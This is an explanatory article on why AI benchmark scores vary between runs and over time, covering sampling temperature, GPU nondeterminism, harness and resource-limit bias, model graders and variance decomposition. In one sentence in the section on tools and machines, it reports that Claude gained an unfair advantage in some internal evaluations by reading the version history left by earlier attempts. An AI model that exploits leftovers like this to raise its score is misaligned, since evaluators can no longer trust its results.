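# Single runs, short time windows and noise in AI evaluation results

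## What one evaluation score can and cannot tell you

An evaluation of an AI system tests what the system can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations to find out whether a new version is better than the old one, buyers use the results to choose between products, and safety teams use them to judge whether a system needs restrictions. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Each task might be an exam question, a coding problem or a scenario in which the system could misbehave. The result is usually one number, often the percentage of tasks the system solved.

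The same AI system scores somewhat differently when it repeats the same tasks, and its score also changes when it is tested on other tasks of the same kind or in another month. Anyone who relies on a score therefore needs some idea of how far it could be from the system's average, and how much of that error would be removed by repeating the test.

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files on its own, attempts 500 programming tasks once each and solves 165 (33%). The previous version solved 155 (31%) of the same tasks, also with one attempt at each. Is the new version better?

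Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) warn in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that a rise of ten solved tasks could come from a lucky run of an unchanged agent. They ran one agent ten times, with identical settings, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects. Its scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%.

Before calling the two points progress, a reader would want to know how much each agent's score varies between repeated runs. It also matters whether both agents had the same tools and instructions, whether the company serving the model changed anything between the two dates, and whether somebody ran the new agent several times and published the best result.

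### A benchmark small enough to calculate by hand

A run is one attempt by a system at one task, and a run of the benchmark is one attempt at every task. Imagine a benchmark of four tasks and an agent that solves task A every time, task B half the time, task C one time in five and task D never. The agent's pass@1 is the probability that one attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i = \frac{1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0}{4} = 42.5\%$$

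Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $p_i$ is the agent's chance of success on task $i$.

No single run of this benchmark can produce the expected score of 42.5%. The agent has a 40% chance of solving exactly one of the four tasks, a 50% chance of solving two and a 10% chance of solving three, so the published score would be 25%, 50% or 75%. Papers often report such a single-run score as pass@1. Bjarnason and colleagues object to this because one success or failure per task is a very rough estimate of the probability $p_i$ that the agent solves it. The fraction of successes over more runs is a better estimate.

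The run-to-run standard deviation is the typical distance of one benchmark run's score from the average over many runs. In the toy example it is 16 percentage points, which is huge because there are only four tasks. (On 500 tasks much of the luck cancels out, and the same researchers measured 0.7 to 1.8 points.) The standard error is the typical distance of an estimate from the value it estimates. For the average of $m$ independent runs with standard deviation $s$, it is

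$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Halving the error takes four times as many runs. On the toy benchmark, four runs reduce the error from 16 points to 8, and sixteen runs reduce it to 4.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. It usually extends about two standard errors to either side, somewhat more when runs are few. The agent that scored between 28.8% and 32.4% averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. With ten runs, that gives a standard error of 0.3 points and an interval from about 30.7% to 32.1%. This interval covers only run noise, the variation in the score when the same system repeats the same tasks. Predicting the agent's score on other tasks of the same kind requires a wider interval that also covers task noise, the variation due to which tasks the benchmark's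 makers happened to pick.

Each agent in the 31%-to-33% case was run only once, so the standard deviation was not measured. If it is 1.5 points, the median in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $1.5 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$ points. If the scores also follow a normal distribution, two runs of an unchanged agent will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and the later run will score at least 2 points higher about one time in six. The spread depends on the model and the tasks, so the 1.5-point figure is only a guide. The result is slight evidence that the new agent is better, because a better agent would produce such a gap more often than an unchanged one, but it is too weak to justify announcing an improvement. For a gap of 10 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that one run of each agent is enough.

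### Noise and bias

Averaging scores over many runs reduces noise, because noise raises some scores and lowers others, but it doesn't reduce bias, which shifts every score in the same direction.

A common source of bias is the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, passes it the task and records the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports in its Gradient Updates newsletter that changing only the harness moves the score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. If the new agent in the 33% case also had a new harness, the lead might be real for the model and harness together without being evidence that the model is better. Hosting can also bias scores. Some of the companies that host open models returned errors or cut answers short, and Epoch AI's comparison of these hosts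 counted a request that still failed after retries as a wrong answer, so such faults could only lower a score.

Noise can also be mistaken for bias. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and got averages from 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Scores varied by a similar amount when the settings were unchanged, and the differences between the averages were not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly explain them.

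### One run, one time window

Readers can easily mistake one run's score for the system's average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a case from work on an evaluation tool called CodeProbe. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks because of a 0.300 advantage on a single task. After three repetitions of each configuration, the lead had shrunk to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, which includes zero. Both configurations now scored 0.800 every time on the task that had produced the lead. The trailing configuration had initially received one unusually low score there, which is an ordinary occurrence, though five tasks prove nothing about evaluations in general.

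Another mistake is to treat results from one time window, the period in which the measurements were taken, as evidence of a lasting level or trend. More runs within that window do not solve the problem. Epoch AI found that hosting companies served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than established models, and adds that such serving bugs tend to accompany a release and disappear later. An evaluator who runs a benchmark thirty times in release week may therefore get a very precise estimate of a level that no longer holds a month later. Jarmak makes a related point about providers that update a model without changing its name. These updates cause drift, a lasting change in behaviour while the user's settings stay the same, which repeated local runs cannot remove.

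A trend over a few scores is no more reliable than a single score. Three monthly scores in a row, such as 31%, 32% and 33%, will come out in rising order one time in six even if the system never changes and its scores vary only at random.

Averaging several runs reduces noise, but the average can still mislead because it can hide how much results vary on individual tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024), a paper on an early coding agent, reports six runs of a benchmark with scores between 17.3% and 18.7% and an average of 17.9%. Those totals make the agent look steady, but it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. It can't have solved more than 17.3% of the tasks every time, since that was its lowest total, so it solved at least 15% of them in some runs but not in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of a task and 0.10 in another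 run of the same task. An average of such scores is of little use to someone who needs that task done every week.

Averages over time hide changes in the same way. A system that succeeds on 40% of tasks for three weeks and on 20% in the fourth has a monthly average of 35%, which doesn't show that its success rate halved in the last week.

### How one run became customary

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, encountered the problem of too few runs well before language-model agents existed. Their results depend on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and averaged the results in two groups of five. The two averages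 looked as if they came from different algorithms. A standard test gave p = 0.0016, so chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. The paper shows only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the experiment demonstrates that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do.

These were training runs, each of which started from scratch and produced a new system, whereas a repeated evaluation tests the same finished system again. Small samples are risky in both cases. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) adds that every paper in Henderson and colleagues' review, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

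Researchers kept relying on a few runs despite the warning, and Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, attributed this to the computation required. Five training runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 GPU days, and 3 to 10 runs was the norm. The team ran each of five well-known algorithms 100 times on a set of 26 games that required less computation. Median scores varied widely between small samples of those runs, and one algorithm may have been better than a rival with a higher published score. A reliable median would have required roughly 50 to 100 runs, far beyond most computing budgets. The team advised researchers with only a handful of runs to report an interval instead of a single number.

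Agent benchmarks made repeated runs expensive again. The pass@1 metric came from tests of short code generation, where another attempt costs little, but an agent's attempt is long. The 60,000 attempts in Bjarnason and colleagues' study used 25.58 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. That is about 426,000 tokens per attempt, or about 213 million for one more pass through 500 tasks. *SWE-agent* gives expense as the reason for scoring a single attempt per task in nearly all its results, with the six-run check as an exception.

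### What published results report

The largest survey of practice is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduce language-model benchmarks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. All 445 appeared at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so the figure leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also doesn't measure how many papers relied on a single run, since researchers can apply a statistical test to the results of one run, or repeat their runs without applying one.

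Papers on agent benchmarks seem to disclose less about how their evaluations were run than papers on older, conventional benchmarks, though the evidence is thin. Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, graded twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe this. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38 and the four conventional ones 0.66. None of the eight disclosed what its model calls cost, even though cost is the reason given in the field for not repeating runs.

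Readers can seldom check a score against a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers public evaluation records, covers 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and for 98.2% of them only one party has reported a result. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator reported one. The developers' entries included none of the basic details another team would need to reproduce the result, and the outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

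Model cards, the fact sheets that accompany published models, have the same gap for training runs. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), 73% of the cards for the most widely used fine-tuned models on Hugging Face give evaluation numbers, but only three cards (1.5%) give results from more than one training run. Two cards state that the published model is the best of three seeds, so its score is a maximum, not an average.

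None of these surveys counts how many agent scores rest on a single run, though Bjarnason and colleagues call it standard practice and *SaaS-Bench* calls it common. It is not universal, however. Epoch AI notes that evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the scores, although it used only 4 runs in its own comparison to save money.

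## Why the same system scores differently each time

The agent that scored between 28.8% and 32.4% on SWE-bench Verified had the same model, instructions and tasks in all ten runs. The runs differed in smaller ways, such as which words the model happened to generate, how the hardware rounded its sums, and how the tools around the model responded. Some evaluations also use a simulated user or a model that grades the result, and both can behave differently each time. A difference at an early stage affects every stage after it.

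### Random choice of tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, the logit, and the software that runs the model converts the logits into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, the same logits give 88% and 12%. At temperature 0, the formula no longer applies, and the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

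A model's outputs often differ between runs even with greedy decoding or a fixed random seed, because the logits change slightly each time. In theory, either setting should make the outputs identical.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

Computers store most of the numbers inside a language model in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding another 4 leaves 1,230 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

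*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example. A short program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and produced 102 different totals.

A model's logits come from many such sums, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can compute a whole sum, but with a small one some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and add the partial results. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a user's logits, although no content passes between the requests.

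Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes between runs. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the timing of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab argues that running a language model hardly ever involves a sum whose order depends on which core finishes first. In its test, a GPU repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and produced the same bits every time. On this account, a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers, but users can't control what others send, so an evaluator would still see unpredictable variation.

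A change in the last digits matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two answers to the same question that diverge at such a point. In the first, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. Near-ties are common in reasoning models, which have many chances to diverge because they write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

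Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

Differences like these don't always change a score. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed only the load on a server, and the answers to 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K (2.5%) changed. The score would move by 2.5 points only if all 33 answers went from right to wrong, or all from wrong to right.

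The effect can be much larger on small benchmarks with long answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these combinations, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Both hardware and batch size varied in these tests, so an evaluator who always uses the same machines may see less variation.

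The model used BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps few significant digits. Switching to the more precise 32-bit format FP32 eliminated the variation on AIME'24 and reduced it to 0.12 points on MATH500, but FP32 takes about twice the memory and time.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that BF16 makes averages over randomly sampled runs less reliable, but their evidence for this is weaker. For the same reasoning model on AIME'24, averages of 16 runs in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six hardware set-ups. Random sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points for averages of 16 runs on 30 problems. With 64 runs per average, the standard deviation for this model was lower in BF16 (0.37 points) than in FP32 (0.74 points).

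### What it costs to make a model repeat itself

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by rewriting the small GPU programs, called kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. They are also slower. In a separate test by Thinking Machines Lab with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

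vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, have since added deterministic modes of this kind. In tests by Xin and colleagues, these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as usual, while their own system, which keeps more of the fast kernels, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on another way to get repeatable output, suggests that the slowdown may be why people use deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification. Both teams present competing systems, so they have some reason to emphasize the slowdown in existing ones.

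Even these modes don't guarantee identical logits. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the batch, how the server split a long prompt, and the use of stored intermediate results. With Llama 3.1 8B, most of the deterministic configurations gave bit-identical logits in every comparison, but with Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations failed in every category of test. A mismatch in the bits doesn't necessarily change the output text. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), kernels unaffected by batch size make results repeatable on one type of GPU but not across types.

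Even if an evaluator makes a system perfectly repeatable, rerunning it only reproduces the same attempt at each task. This helps with debugging, but it doesn't show how often the system would succeed under the settings its users choose.

### Sixty thousand attempts

Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology measured the size of these effects for a coding agent. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B further trained on agentic coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each model in two harnesses: nano-agent, a minimal harness they wrote, and R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview was trained.

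The researchers tested every pair of model and harness at the temperature the model's developers recommend (0.6, 1.0 and 0.2 respectively) and again at temperature 0, making twelve configurations. They ran each one ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts and 1.88 million tool calls. They ran the two Qwen-based models on their own GPUs and used Devstral-2 through its developer's online service, so a fault in one serving set-up can't explain all the results.

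Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores lay 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. That fits the standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points, since ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations. Results for two pairs of model and harness show the pattern:

| Model and harness | Temperature | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
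| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 points | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 points | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 points | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 points | 19.8% | 25.2% |

The standard deviation was not lower at temperature 0 in any of the six pairs, and in four it was higher than at the recommended temperature. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and none of the four increases would be statistically significant on its own. So there is no good evidence that temperature 0 makes scores noisier, but also no sign of the steadiness people expect from it.

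Setting the temperature to 0 did change what the evaluation measured. DeepSWE-preview fell by 11 points on nano-agent, from 31.4% to 20.4%, and by 15 on R2E-Gym, from 34.4% to 19.2%. These drops are far too large to be noise between runs. Devstral-2's score hardly changed in either harness. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems, which is plausible, though the experiment doesn't test why the score fell. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may get a biased estimate of how the model performs in normal use.

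The harness had an even larger effect. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature. The harnesses differ in several ways, including the maximum number of tool calls (500 in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym).

### How two runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task to find the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 1.0 and token 32 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 delayed the first difference, but a delay of fifty tokens is unlikely to matter in an attempt that continues for thousands. The first difference typically came within the first 1% of the attempt.

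After that, the model continues from different text in each run. A different sentence can lead to a different command, and the model then reads that command's output along with the earlier text.

In one example, the task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice on nano-agent at temperature 0. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, the first run began to write about searching for the Paginator class, and the second about checking the Django source code. The first run then searched within a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, looked at more of the code and solved the task.

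The researchers chose this pair as an illustration. They don't report any more attempts starting from token 94, so a later difference may have decided the outcome. But the example shows that two attempts can be identical for a whole paragraph and still end in opposite results.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, gives an agent feedback from a simulated user only after its first attempt fails, so first attempts should be the same with or without the simulated user. But at temperature 0, first attempts changed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) for one model and 104 of 820 (12.7%) for another. The comparison can't separate the effect of rounding from that of tools or timing.

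### Some systems vary much less

The three models in the KTH experiment date from 2025, and newer systems don't all vary to the same extent. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks. The average score was 90.8% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and 48 of the 50 tasks received the same score in all five runs. Each task is worth two points, so occasional changes in the other two tasks are enough to produce that deviation.

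Run noise comes from tasks that a system solves in some runs but not in others. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, to make these tasks visible. In five runs, the model passed the automatic checks every time on 15 of 32 scenarios, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, because much of the variation on individual scenarios cancelled out.

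*Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested eight agents three times each on making whole programs run faster. The standard deviation of an agent's score ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. The most variable agent, Hy4-Preview, scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%. It still came first in all three rounds because its lead was large enough. The agents that changed places had similar scores.

Scores may vary more on long tasks with many dependent steps. *SaaS-Bench* attributes the swings on its office tasks to early choices that determine which later steps remain possible. On one expense-claim task, Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A model called Doubao scored 0.10 all three times, so a consistent score may only mean that the system fails consistently. Three attempts at one task are too few to show how general this pattern is.

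### Tools, machines and the network

A coding agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. The same command can take longer in one run than in another, downloads can fail, and programs can run out of memory. If a task has a time limit, a delay can make the agent fail it.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's cluster treated this amount as a hard limit and shut down any container (the isolated environment in which a task runs) that exceeded it even for a moment. The official leaderboard's hosting service enforced the recommendations less strictly.

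The company then tested one Claude model under six resource settings, keeping the harness and tasks the same. The strictest setting allowed exactly the recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. Infrastructure errors fell each time the limit was loosened, from 5.8% to 0.5% overall. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

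Most of the gain in success rate came above three times the recommended resources. Increasing resources to that level cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but did not change the success rate significantly (p = 0.40). Anthropic explains that most of the attempts that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. The extra resources may still have helped, since p = 0.40 doesn't rule out an effect and scores in this range differed by almost 2 points. Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes can't account for that whole rise, which also came from the agent using methods that the tighter limits had made impossible.

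On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, for example, some AI models begin by installing many Python packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. The limit can therefore favour one model over another.

A resource limit biases results because it disadvantages the same memory-intensive methods in every run. Random crashes, such as those from a brief network fault, affect different tasks in each run, so their effect on which tasks succeed is noise.

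Random crashes can also bias a score if the evaluator counts each one as a failure. Suppose an agent would solve 300 of 500 tasks (60%) without crashes, but 2% of its attempts crash at random. It loses six solutions in an average run, which lowers its score by 1.2 points. Some runs lose three and others nine, and averaging over more runs reduces this scatter but not the average loss. Rerunning only the crashed attempts would remove the bias, provided the agent's own behaviour didn't cause the crashes.

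Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across ten attempts at each of 227 problems, the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. The company reports that scores rose steadily with memory but gives no significance test for this difference. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

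The same article mentions anecdotally that success rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because the online service running the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. Anthropic has not measured the effect, so any claim of a daily pattern needs separate evidence.

Runs can also influence one another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that several attempts may fail together because they share a machine that is short of memory. Ten such failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so a standard error that treats them as independent will be too small. Leftover files can instead raise scores. In some internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

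### Simulated users and model graders

Evaluations of customer-service agents often use a second language model to play the customer. This model also samples its replies, so the conversation can change between runs even if the agent behaves consistently. The simulated customer may give an order number in its first message in one run, but give it only when the agent asks in the next.

A third model may then grade the conversation. Code can check whether a booking exists in a database, but it is harder to write a rule that checks whether an agent was polite. Anthropic lists inconsistency among the weaknesses of model graders, along with their cost and the need to compare their judgments with people's.

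*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and work with images, measured variation from the grader separately. It first repeated whole evaluations three times, each with a new environment, simulated user and agent run. The standard deviation was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. The grader then judged the same finished transcripts three times, which gave standard deviations of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6.

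Subtracting one set of figures from the other would not show how much noise the agent and the simulated user add, because GPT-5.4 ran in different modes in the two tests and three repetitions are too few for a reliable standard deviation. For Kimi 2.6, the grader alone appears to vary more than the whole evaluation. The results still suggest that a model grader can add about as much noise as the other sources together. The simulated user's share is unknown because neither test varied it alone.

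The balance was different in *AgentLens*, which combines automatic checks with a model's judgments. Whether the agent passed the automatic checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score. The judged components accounted for less, and some of their variation presumably reflected real differences in the work.

Graders that always give the same verdict can still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic corrected the errors and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

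## Which noise repetition reduces and which it leaves

Averaging ten runs of a benchmark removes much of the run noise but none of the task noise, since all ten runs use the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to separate these two kinds of noise for language models, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures both on a range of benchmarks.

### Splitting the variance

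The method works with variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because the variances of independent errors add up and their standard deviations do not. Miller treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar tasks. A system's result on a task from that supply is uncertain because some tasks are harder than others, and also because the system may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. If every result is simply right or wrong, the total variance splits like this:

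$$\underbrace{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total variance}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{task variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{run variance}}$$

As before, $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these chances.

The toy benchmark with success rates of 100%, 50%, 20% and 0% has a task variance of 0.142 and a run variance of 0.1025, which add up to 0.244. Only the tasks at 50% and 20% contribute to the run variance, since the other two come out the same every time. Dividing 0.1025 by the number of tasks, four, and taking the square root gives 0.16, which is the run-to-run standard deviation of 16 points given earlier.

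With $K$ runs of each task, the run variance shrinks by a factor of $K$. Averaging over $N$ tasks then divides everything by $N$:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\text{task variance} + \text{run variance}/K}{N}$$

More tasks reduce both kinds of noise, but more runs reduce only the run noise.

### An example with 500 tasks

Take a benchmark of 500 tasks and a system that solves 50% of them on average. The total variance is 0.25. How it splits depends on how the success rates are spread over the tasks, and for this Wang uses a distribution called Beta($p$, 1−$p$), where $p$ is the system's average. At 50% it is U-shaped. About a fifth of the tasks have a success rate below 10%, another fifth have one above 90%, and the rest lie between. The task variance and the run variance are then both 0.125. (They are equal at any other average too, though smaller.)

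| Runs per task | Standard error from run noise alone | Standard error from run noise and task noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 points | 2.24 points |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.59 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.58 |

Going from one run to ten cuts the combined standard error by about a quarter. The next ninety runs cut it by another 4%, and no number of runs gets it below 1.58 points.

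The run noise in this example is realistic. The Beta distribution predicts a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.58 points for one run of 500 tasks, and the median was 1.5 points among the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran on SWE-bench Verified. Most of those agents scored well below 50%, where the predicted standard deviation is slightly lower (1.5 points at an average score of 35%).

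The fit is worse for some individual agents. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in the nano-agent harness, which should give a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but the measured value was 1.1. Ten runs are too few to establish a discrepancy of that size. However, the Beta distribution also predicts that this agent would solve 38% of the tasks in five out of five attempts, and it solved 49.1%. The agent therefore seems to solve more tasks reliably than the distribution predicts, which would make its scores vary less between runs.

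### How much of the noise repetition can remove

A single run does not reveal how the variance splits, because the total depends only on the average score. Four systems that all average 50% on 500 tasks can differ greatly in what they gain from repetition:

| Success rates across tasks | Task variance | Run variance | Standard error, 1 run | 10 runs | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 0 | 0.250 | 2.24 points | 0.71 points | 0 points |
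| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.083 | 0.167 | 2.24 | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2.24 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Half the tasks always solved, half never | 0.250 | 0 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Miller gives an example in which the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. More runs can reduce it further, but never by more than two thirds in total.

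Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured task variance as a share of total variance for models that use web search and other tools. They ran each question 64 times for most models. Task variance made up 30% to 77% of the total on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. It made up 50% to 71% on a sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. The Beta distribution gives a share of 50%, which is a reasonable first guess but a poor substitute for measurement.

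Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting this share as a measure of how consistent an agent is, but an agent with a higher share can have a score that varies more from run to run. On the hardest level of GAIA, the share was 30% for GPT-4o and 63% for GPT-5, which they take as evidence that GPT-5 is more consistent. But GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of those questions correctly, and a system that fails nearly every question has little room to vary. By the formula above, GPT-4o's score on the 26 questions would vary by about 4.1 points from run to run, while the score of GPT-5, which answered 44.2% correctly, would vary by about 5.9 points.

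Separating task variance from run variance takes at least two runs per task, and with only a few runs the task variance is easy to get wrong. Each task's average still contains some run noise, so the averages are more spread out than the true success rates. With five runs in the 500-task example, the variance of the averages would be 0.150 instead of 0.125. Adding tasks doesn't help, because each new task's average contains as much run noise, on average, as the others. The correction is to estimate the run variance, divide it by the number of runs per task and subtract the result from the variance of the averages. Wang tested this on the differences between two models' results on MATH500, where task variance is small. Without the correction, the estimated task variance was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

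For run noise, the results on individual tasks are also more informative than the overall scores. An evaluator with five runs of a benchmark could calculate the variance of the five totals. Alternatively, the evaluator could calculate the variance within each task, average it over the tasks and divide by $N$. Both methods aim at the same number, but Wang simulated 100 tasks with a 50% success rate and found that the variance of the estimate from the totals was about 500 times as large. (The advantage is smaller when success rates are far from 50%. At 20% it is about 90 times.)

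Lowering the temperature is a bad way to reduce run noise because it can increase task noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. Miller points out that this removes the run variance but triples the task variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The system moves from the second row of the table to the last, where repetition is useless. Wang saw a milder version of this effect on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. When he compared models, run noise was larger than task noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

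On multiple-choice tests where the model answers with a single token, the evaluator can read off the probability the model assigned to the correct token. That probability is $p_i$ itself, so there is no run noise to average away. This doesn't work for agents, or for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

### When the choice of tasks matters

If a company cares only about a fixed list of 500 reports that an agent has to produce every month, only run noise matters, and ten runs give a standard error of 0.50 points. Wang's examples of this kind are a driving theory test with published questions and an important open problem in mathematics.

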